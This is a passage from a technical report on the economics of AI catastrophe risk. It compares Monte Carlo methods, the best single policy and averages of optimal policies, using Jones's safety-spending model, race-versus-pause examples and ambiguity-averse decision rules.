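The standard error shows whether the simulation has enough draws to support a verdict. In the one-time-risk example with uncertain growth, the difference between the policies has a standard deviation of 17.8, much larger than its mean of −2.4. With 100 draws the standard error is 1.8, and about one simulation in eleven would wrongly rank racing above pausing. With 1,000 draws the standard error is 0.56, and that mistake would almost never happen.

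A simulation can have a small standard error and still miss an important case. In Tarsney's comparison of a survival grant with a health grant, the ranking depends on a combination of assumptions with a probability of one in a million. A simulation with 100,000 draws has a 90% chance of never sampling that combination, in which case it would rank the health grant higher with a small standard error.

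The modeller can check for this problem by removing the few most influential draws to see whether the verdict changes, and by rerunning the simulation with new random numbers. If a rare case decides the result, it is better to compute welfare in that case directly, weight it by its probability and simulate the rest.

If the expected value is infinite, taking more draws won't make the simulated average converge. This happens for an undiscounted future when the yearly hazard is exponentially distributed. With a mean hazard of 1%, each tenfold increase in the number of draws tends to raise the average by about 230.

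### What published AI models report

Most models in this literature give only point estimates or ranges of them. Jones's original paper compares a few values of each input, and Growiec and Prettner cover a much wider grid, but neither assigns probabilities to the values.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between countries that must either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It includes uncertainty about the capability needed to build superintelligence but fixes the risk at 15%. Fixing the risk does not affect the results if 15% is the mean of the planner's beliefs and payoffs are linear in the risk, but if 15% is the median, it could be far too low.

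Gan compares policies under ten assumptions about how safety research works, but does not average over safety productivity. We averaged the ten results with equal weights. In the baseline, a 12-month pause with all computing power serving customers lowers the probability of catastrophe by 12.3 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for a ceiling on the monthly hazard. The ranking reverses in the average over all ten assumptions, where the pause lowers the probability by 11.8 points and the ceiling by 21.0.

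That reversal is only suggestive, because equal weights are arbitrary. Gan also adjusts each policy separately for each version so that the policy always uses a year of delay. The average therefore describes a regulator who learns how safety research works before setting the rules.

Bostrom comes closer to a full treatment of uncertainty. Most of the paper's tables give the best launch date for a known initial risk and a known rate of safety progress. Later in the paper, Bostrom assigns equal probability to seven initial risks between 1% and 99% and calculates the policy with the highest expected utility when safety tests provide information along the way. Bostrom warns that these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, in which the decision-maker knows the initial risk.

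The seven initial risks average 50%. If safety work reduces all of them by the same proportion, expected utility at any fixed launch date is linear in the initial risk, so without tests the best date would be the same as for a known risk of 50%. Under that assumption, uncertainty about the initial risk affects the choice only because the decision-maker can learn from the tests and respond.

Jones's paper on safety spending is the only one covered here that reports both a result at baseline inputs and an average over uncertain inputs. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP at the baseline and averages 8.1% across 10 million draws of the inputs. Jones computes the best spending for each draw and then averages those amounts, so the difference between the two figures is not a Jensen gap in welfare. The baseline also differs from the mean inputs in one respect, because it assumes that the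 danger arrives after 10 years, while the simulated period ranges from 5 to 20 years with a mean of 12.5. The 8.1% is an average of optimal amounts, each for a planner who knows the inputs, although an article from Stanford's business school, Stanford GSB (2026), describes the figure of about 8% simply as optimal spending.

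## The best policy under uncertainty and the average of the best policies

A planner who doesn't know the inputs can't choose a different amount of safety spending for each draw, as Jones's simulation does. One amount has to serve in every case. The question "how much?" therefore has three possible answers, for a policy p, an uncertain input X and welfare W(p, X):

- The best policy at the mean inputs maximises W(p, E[X]).
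- The average of the best policies takes the best p for each possible X and averages them.
- The best single policy maximises expected welfare, E[W(p, X)].

A planner who must act before learning X needs the policy that maximizes expected welfare. The best policy at the expected value of X is a plug-in answer, with the errors described in earlier sections. Taking the average of the best policies for each value of X averages policies instead of welfare, and the resulting policy can be bad for every possible value of X.

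### How long to run AI when the hazard is 1% or 2%

Jones's first model with log utility and 10% growth gives a simple example. A year of life is worth 6 today and 6 + 0.1T after T years of advanced AI, so welfare per year is e^(−δT) × (6 + 0.1T). If the planner knows the hazard δ, the best length is

T* = 1/δ − 60

or zero if that is negative. At Jones's two illustrative hazards of 1% and 2% a year, the best lengths are 40 years and zero. Suppose the two hazards are equally likely.

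| Policy | Years of AI | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 6.000 |
| Best at the mean hazard of 1.5% | 6.7 | 6.036 |
| Best single policy | 7.5 | 6.036 |
| Average of the best policies | 20 | 5.956 |
| Best if the hazard is 1% | 40 | 5.598 |

The average of the best policies is worse than never starting. Twenty years is too short if the hazard is 1%, reducing welfare by 0.15, and much too long if it is 2%, reducing welfare by 0.64.

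The average is so high for two reasons. First, the formula for T* is convex in the hazard, so averaging its values of 40 and −10 gives 15 years, compared with 6.7 at the mean hazard. Second, a race can't have a negative length, so the −10 is replaced with zero, which raises the average to 20.

The best single policy is slightly longer than the plug-in answer because dangerous worlds tend to end early. After 7.5 years the average hazard among surviving worlds has fallen from 1.5% to 1.481%, and 1/0.01481 − 60 is 7.5. The plug-in answer is almost as good as the correct one here, but it is less accurate when the possible hazards are more spread out. If the hazard is either 0.5% or 2.5%, the mean is still 1.5% and the plug-in answer is still 6.7 years, but the best single policy is 13 years and the average of the best policies is 70 years.

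### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should spend to make AI safer. People divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x. A one-time risk δ(x) arrives at the end of a period of T years, and more spending makes it smaller. The planner maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c = y − x

V is the utility of the rest of people's lives if they survive, and β discounts it to the present. The best amount of spending satisfies the first-order condition

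u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility people lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is the utility they gain from the extra chance of living.

Jones rearranges this condition to roughly estimate s, the share of income spent on safety. The ratio s/(1 − s) equals the product of three numbers: the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, the remaining risk, and the value of a life in years of consumption. Using values Jones considers cautious (0.01, 1% and 180), the share is about 1.8% of GDP.

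The full calculation needs a formula for how spending reduces risk. With income set to 1, so that x equals s, Jones's formula is

δ(s) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−ks)), with k = −T × ln(1 − ξ)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀, and unlimited spending would remove a fraction φ of it. The effectiveness ξ is the fraction of this removable risk that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate. Jones gives each uncertain input a baseline value and a uniform distribution.

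| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Removable fraction, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The value of 180 is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000. Jones reduces it to account for the years that pass before the danger arrives, since a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left after a decade. The discount factor is 0.99 a year, γ is 2, and future generations get no weight.

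At the baseline, spending one year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best share of GDP to spend is 15.8%, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. This share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. Counting a future population as large as today's, with each life worth twice as much because it has yet to begin, raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

In the simulation, the best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1%. It is zero in 33.1% of draws and at least 1% in 65.1%. Zero is best when even the first dollar of spending costs more than it brings, because the risk is tiny or spending can do little to reduce it.

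### One spending share for every draw

A planner who has to choose before learning the inputs needs a single share. Jones doesn't report it, but it follows from the same first-order condition, with the right side averaged over the distributions. Because γ is 2 and income is 1, u′(c) is (1 − s)^(−2), so the condition becomes

(1 − s)^(−2) = E[φδ₀v × 0.99^T × (1 − T/40) × ke^(−ks)]

where v is the value of life before Jones's adjustment for the passing years.

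The inputs φ, δ₀ and v multiply the rest of the expression and are independent in Jones's simulation, so only their means matter. The product of those means is 0.5 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.9. The rest must be averaged over effectiveness, ξ, and timing, T. For a given T, averaging ke^(−ks) over ξ gives almost exactly T/(1 + Ts)², and we averaged this numerically over T from 5 to 20 years. At s = 10.6% the average is 1.39, so the right side is 0.9 × 1.39 = 1.25. The left side is 1/0.894², which is also 1.25, so the best single share is about 10.6% of GDP.

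| Calculation | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 15.8% |
| Exact means of the distributions | 14.4% |
| Uncertain effectiveness, other inputs at their means | 10.7% |
| All five inputs uncertain, one share for every draw | 10.6% |
| Average of the best shares | 8.1% |

The drop from 15.8% to 14.4% occurs because, at the mean inputs, the danger arrives later and effectiveness is 0.495 instead of 0.5. Uncertainty accounts for only the remaining fall to 10.6%, and nearly all of that is due to uncertainty about effectiveness.

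Uncertainty about the effectiveness of safety spending lowers the best share of GDP to spend on safety. An extra dollar does little good if spending hardly works, or if it works so well that earlier dollars have already removed almost all the risk that spending can remove. When society already spends 15.8% of GDP for ten years, an extra dollar does the most good at an effectiveness of 0.47, very close to the baseline of 0.5. Averaged over the full range of effectiveness, it removes only about 65% as much risk as at the baseline. Jones's variations show the same pattern, with a best share of 7.2% at an effectiveness of 0.2 and 12.5% at 0.8, both below 15.8%.

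The average of the best shares is lower still, because the best share rises less than proportionally with the size of the risk. Suppose only δ₀ is uncertain and is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The best shares are zero and 23.2%, which average 11.6%. But the benefit of spending is linear in δ₀, so a planner who doesn't know which case is true should act as if the risk were 1% and spend 15.8%.

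The average of the best policies was too high in the race example and is too low here. The error can be in either direction because the direction depends on how the best policy responds to the inputs, which can be quite different from how welfare responds.

The error in spending also does much less harm. Under Jones's welfare function and distributions, spending 8.1% instead of 10.6% would lose about 3% of the gain from safety spending, and spending 15.8% would lose about 10%. In Jones's other simulations, the average of the best shares is further below the best single share. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average is 20.7% and we calculate a best single share of about 27%. With the modest concern for future generations described above, the average is 18.4% and the best single share is 21%.

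### What the spending figures leave out

All these shares probably understate the cost of safety. Spending continues for T years, but Jones's welfare function counts people's utility from consumption during that period only once, while it measures the value of life in years of consumption. At the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Remaining life is worth about 122 years of consumption after discounting, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years.

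Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect on the baseline result as dividing the risk by ten, and Jones notes that a risk of 0.1% would make zero spending optimal. The best single share for the full set of distributions is also zero when the cost is counted this way. The average of the best shares would still be positive, because some draws combine a high risk with very effective spending. Spending that average share would give lower expected welfare than spending nothing.

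There is still a case for safety spending, because Jones's risk of 1% is lower than many experts' estimates. When the cost is counted every year, some spending is worthwhile if the mean risk is above about 1.9%. If the risk is uniformly distributed between zero and 10%, with a mean of 5%, the best single share of GDP to spend on safety is about 5%.

Jones has not published new estimates since the working paper. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases considered, and Jones's slides from August 2025 contain the same simulation results as the working paper. In a later talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones makes a more modest case, calling it easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion.

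Government spending suggests a much lower value of life than the one Jones uses. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on the chapter, Chevalier (2025) considers defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. Chevalier estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion to reduce the ten-year probability of losing its population by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method gives for a ten-year horizon. In Jones's model, with the cost counted only once, a value that low would make zero the optimal spending at the baseline inputs and also the best single share.

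Chevalier does not conclude that the lower value is right. The public may misjudge small probabilities, and each country has an incentive to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone, so asteroid spending is better evidence of what governments will do than of what they should do.

Safety spending may also be hard to separate from the choice between racing and pausing. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Their cost then includes forgone growth, which Jones's model leaves out because it takes income as given.

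### When averaging the best policies makes sense

Climate economists have made the same mistake with Monte Carlo simulations. In *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, Lemoine and Rudik (2017) describe the usual procedure. A modeller draws a value for the climate's sensitivity to emissions, finds the best emissions policy for that value, repeats this many times and averages the policies. They point out that the modeller is uncertain about the sensitivity, but the policymaker inside each run knows it. The procedure therefore assumes that the sensitivity is unknown today but will be known before anyone has to set policy.

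If that assumption is true, the average is useful as a forecast. If a government will learn all of Jones's inputs before it spends anything, its expected budget is 8.1% of GDP. A finance ministry could plan for that amount while knowing that there is a one-in-three chance of spending nothing. But the government would almost never spend exactly 8.1%, because it would choose the best amount for the inputs it had learned.

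Averaging welfare across these runs gives the expected welfare of a planner who learns the hazard before starting. In the race example, this planner will run AI for 40 years if the hazard is 1% and never start if it is 2%. The expected welfare is 6.35, compared with 6.04 for the best single policy. The difference of 0.32 is the *expected value of perfect information*, the most welfare that the planner should be willing to give up to learn the hazard first. It is almost nine times the 0.036 that the planner gains by running AI for 7.5 years instead of never starting. Reporting 6.35 as the expected welfare of racing without that knowledge would greatly overstate the case for racing.

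Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, compared averaged runs with true optimisation in a full climate model, a version of DICE in which the damage from warming was uncertain. In the true optimisation, the decision maker took account of all possible futures in every period. The averaged runs got the size of uncertainty's effect on policy wrong, and sometimes even its sign. Their policy implications were also contradictory, because uncertainty moved the average rate of emission cuts and the average spending on those cuts in opposite directions.

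The race example has a similar problem, because the average of the best policies depends on how the modeller measures a policy. Averaging the two optimal lengths, 40 years and zero, gives 20 years. Since 40 years of AI multiply consumption by 55, averaging final consumption instead gives 28 times today's level. AI would reach that after 33 years. Averaging the probability of extinction gives 16.5%, which corresponds to 12 years at the mean hazard. The best single policy is 7.5 years whichever measure is used.

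Lemoine and Rudik also work out when averaging the best policies would give the right answer. In a two-period example, the correct calculation averages the possible harms from an extra ton of emissions and then finds the best emissions level for that average. The Monte Carlo calculation finds the best level for each possible harm and then averages the levels. The two agree if marginal utility is linear in the policy and second-period policy would be the same in both calculations. Most standard utility functions, including CRRA utility, violate the first condition, and Lemoine and Rudik consider the second unlikely to hold.

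A planner who will learn something later can improve on even the best single policy. Lemoine and Rudik distinguish a plan that fixes every future action in advance from a rule that responds to what happens. Suppose the planner in the race example can start AI now and will learn the true hazard after five years. The best rule is to start, then continue to year 40 if the hazard is 1% and stop at year five if it is 2%. Expected welfare is 6.29, so the rule provides about four fifths of the value of knowing the hazard from the beginning. The rule requires that the planner be able to stop, which a race between companies or countries might not allow.

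Learning only that humanity has survived would not change the plan. The choice of 7.5 years already accounts for the lower average hazard in worlds that last that long, so a planner who reaches year five with no other information should still end the race at 7.5 years.

Lashkari suggests extending Jones's model so that decisions about AI and information about its dangers develop together over time. Such a model is much harder to solve because the value of acting today depends on the best action in every situation that might follow, and each situation includes what the planner has learned by then.

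### Ambiguity aversion and max-min rules

Maximising expected welfare requires probabilities for all the inputs, and a planner may not trust any particular set of them. Lashkari therefore raises the possibility of *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of unknown probabilities over and above the dislike of risk. In its most extreme form, the planner follows a *max-min rule*: for each policy, find the lowest welfare that any plausible set of beliefs implies, then choose the policy for which this lowest figure is highest. In Lashkari's notation, the planner solves

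max over a, min over π ∈ Π, of π(a) × u(catastrophe, a) + (1 − π(a)) × u(no catastrophe, a)

where a is the policy, π(a) is the probability of catastrophe under it and Π is the set of beliefs that the planner can't rule out.

The rule strongly favours pausing in most of the examples in this report. If the hazard could be 2% a year, the planner never starts the race, even if a hazard of 1% is far more likely. The planner makes the same choice when the possible hazards are 0.1% and 2.9%, although a 40-year race had the higher expected welfare in that case. If growth with AI could be as low as 2%, the same as without it, the planner rejects AI if there is any chance of extinction.

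But this happens because the pause had a known outcome in those examples. Suppose that, in the one-time-risk model with γ = 2, growth could be as low as zero without AI but would be at least 2% with it. The pause is then worth 300 in its worst case. If the risk from AI is at most 5%, the race is worth at least 0.95 × 325 = 309, so a max-min planner should race. The rule favours the policy with the better worst case, which need not be the more cautious one.

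Its effect on safety spending depends on which input is ambiguous. If only the initial risk is ambiguous, the worst case is a 2% risk, and the planner spends 23.2% of GDP. If effectiveness could also be zero, as in Jones's distribution, spending achieves nothing in the worst case, so the planner spends nothing. With the other inputs at their baselines, a planner who can rule out values below 0.2 for both effectiveness and the removable fraction should spend 2.0% of GDP.

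This is a serious weakness when the rule is applied to safety. Doubt about the size of the danger leads to high spending, but doubt about whether safety work succeeds can lead to no spending, even if the chance of complete failure is tiny. Gan's guarantee for the lowest plausible productivity of safety research was similarly sensitive to which values a regulator can rule out.

Weaker forms of ambiguity aversion still use the probabilities. One form replaces expected welfare with

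(Σ pᵢWᵢ^(1−A))^(1/(1−A))

where pᵢ is the probability of case i, Wᵢ is welfare in that case and A measures aversion to ambiguity. An A of zero gives ordinary expected welfare, and a higher A gives more weight to the worse cases. In a 2017 presentation on climate policy, van der Ploeg (2017) applied this formula to a policymaker who is unsure whether climate scientists or climate deniers are right. Without ambiguity aversion, the best peak warming rises from 3.4 to 7 degrees as the probability that the deniers are right increases. As A grows without limit, the best peak falls to 3.4 degrees whatever that probability is.

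The race example behaves the same way. With equal odds of a 1% or 2% hazard, the best single policy is 7.5 years when A is zero. It is 6.7 years when A is 1, which matches the plug-in answer exactly because the formula then averages the logarithm of welfare, and that logarithm is linear in the hazard. The best length falls to 3.4 years when A is 10 and about seven months when A is 100. As A grows without limit, the policy approaches never starting, as under the max-min rule.

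A planner can also doubt the models themselves. In *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021) analyze climate policy by separating uncertainty about which model is right from the concern that every model is misspecified. For AI, the second concern is at least as serious, because a set of plausible constant hazard rates is of little use if the hazard is not constant.
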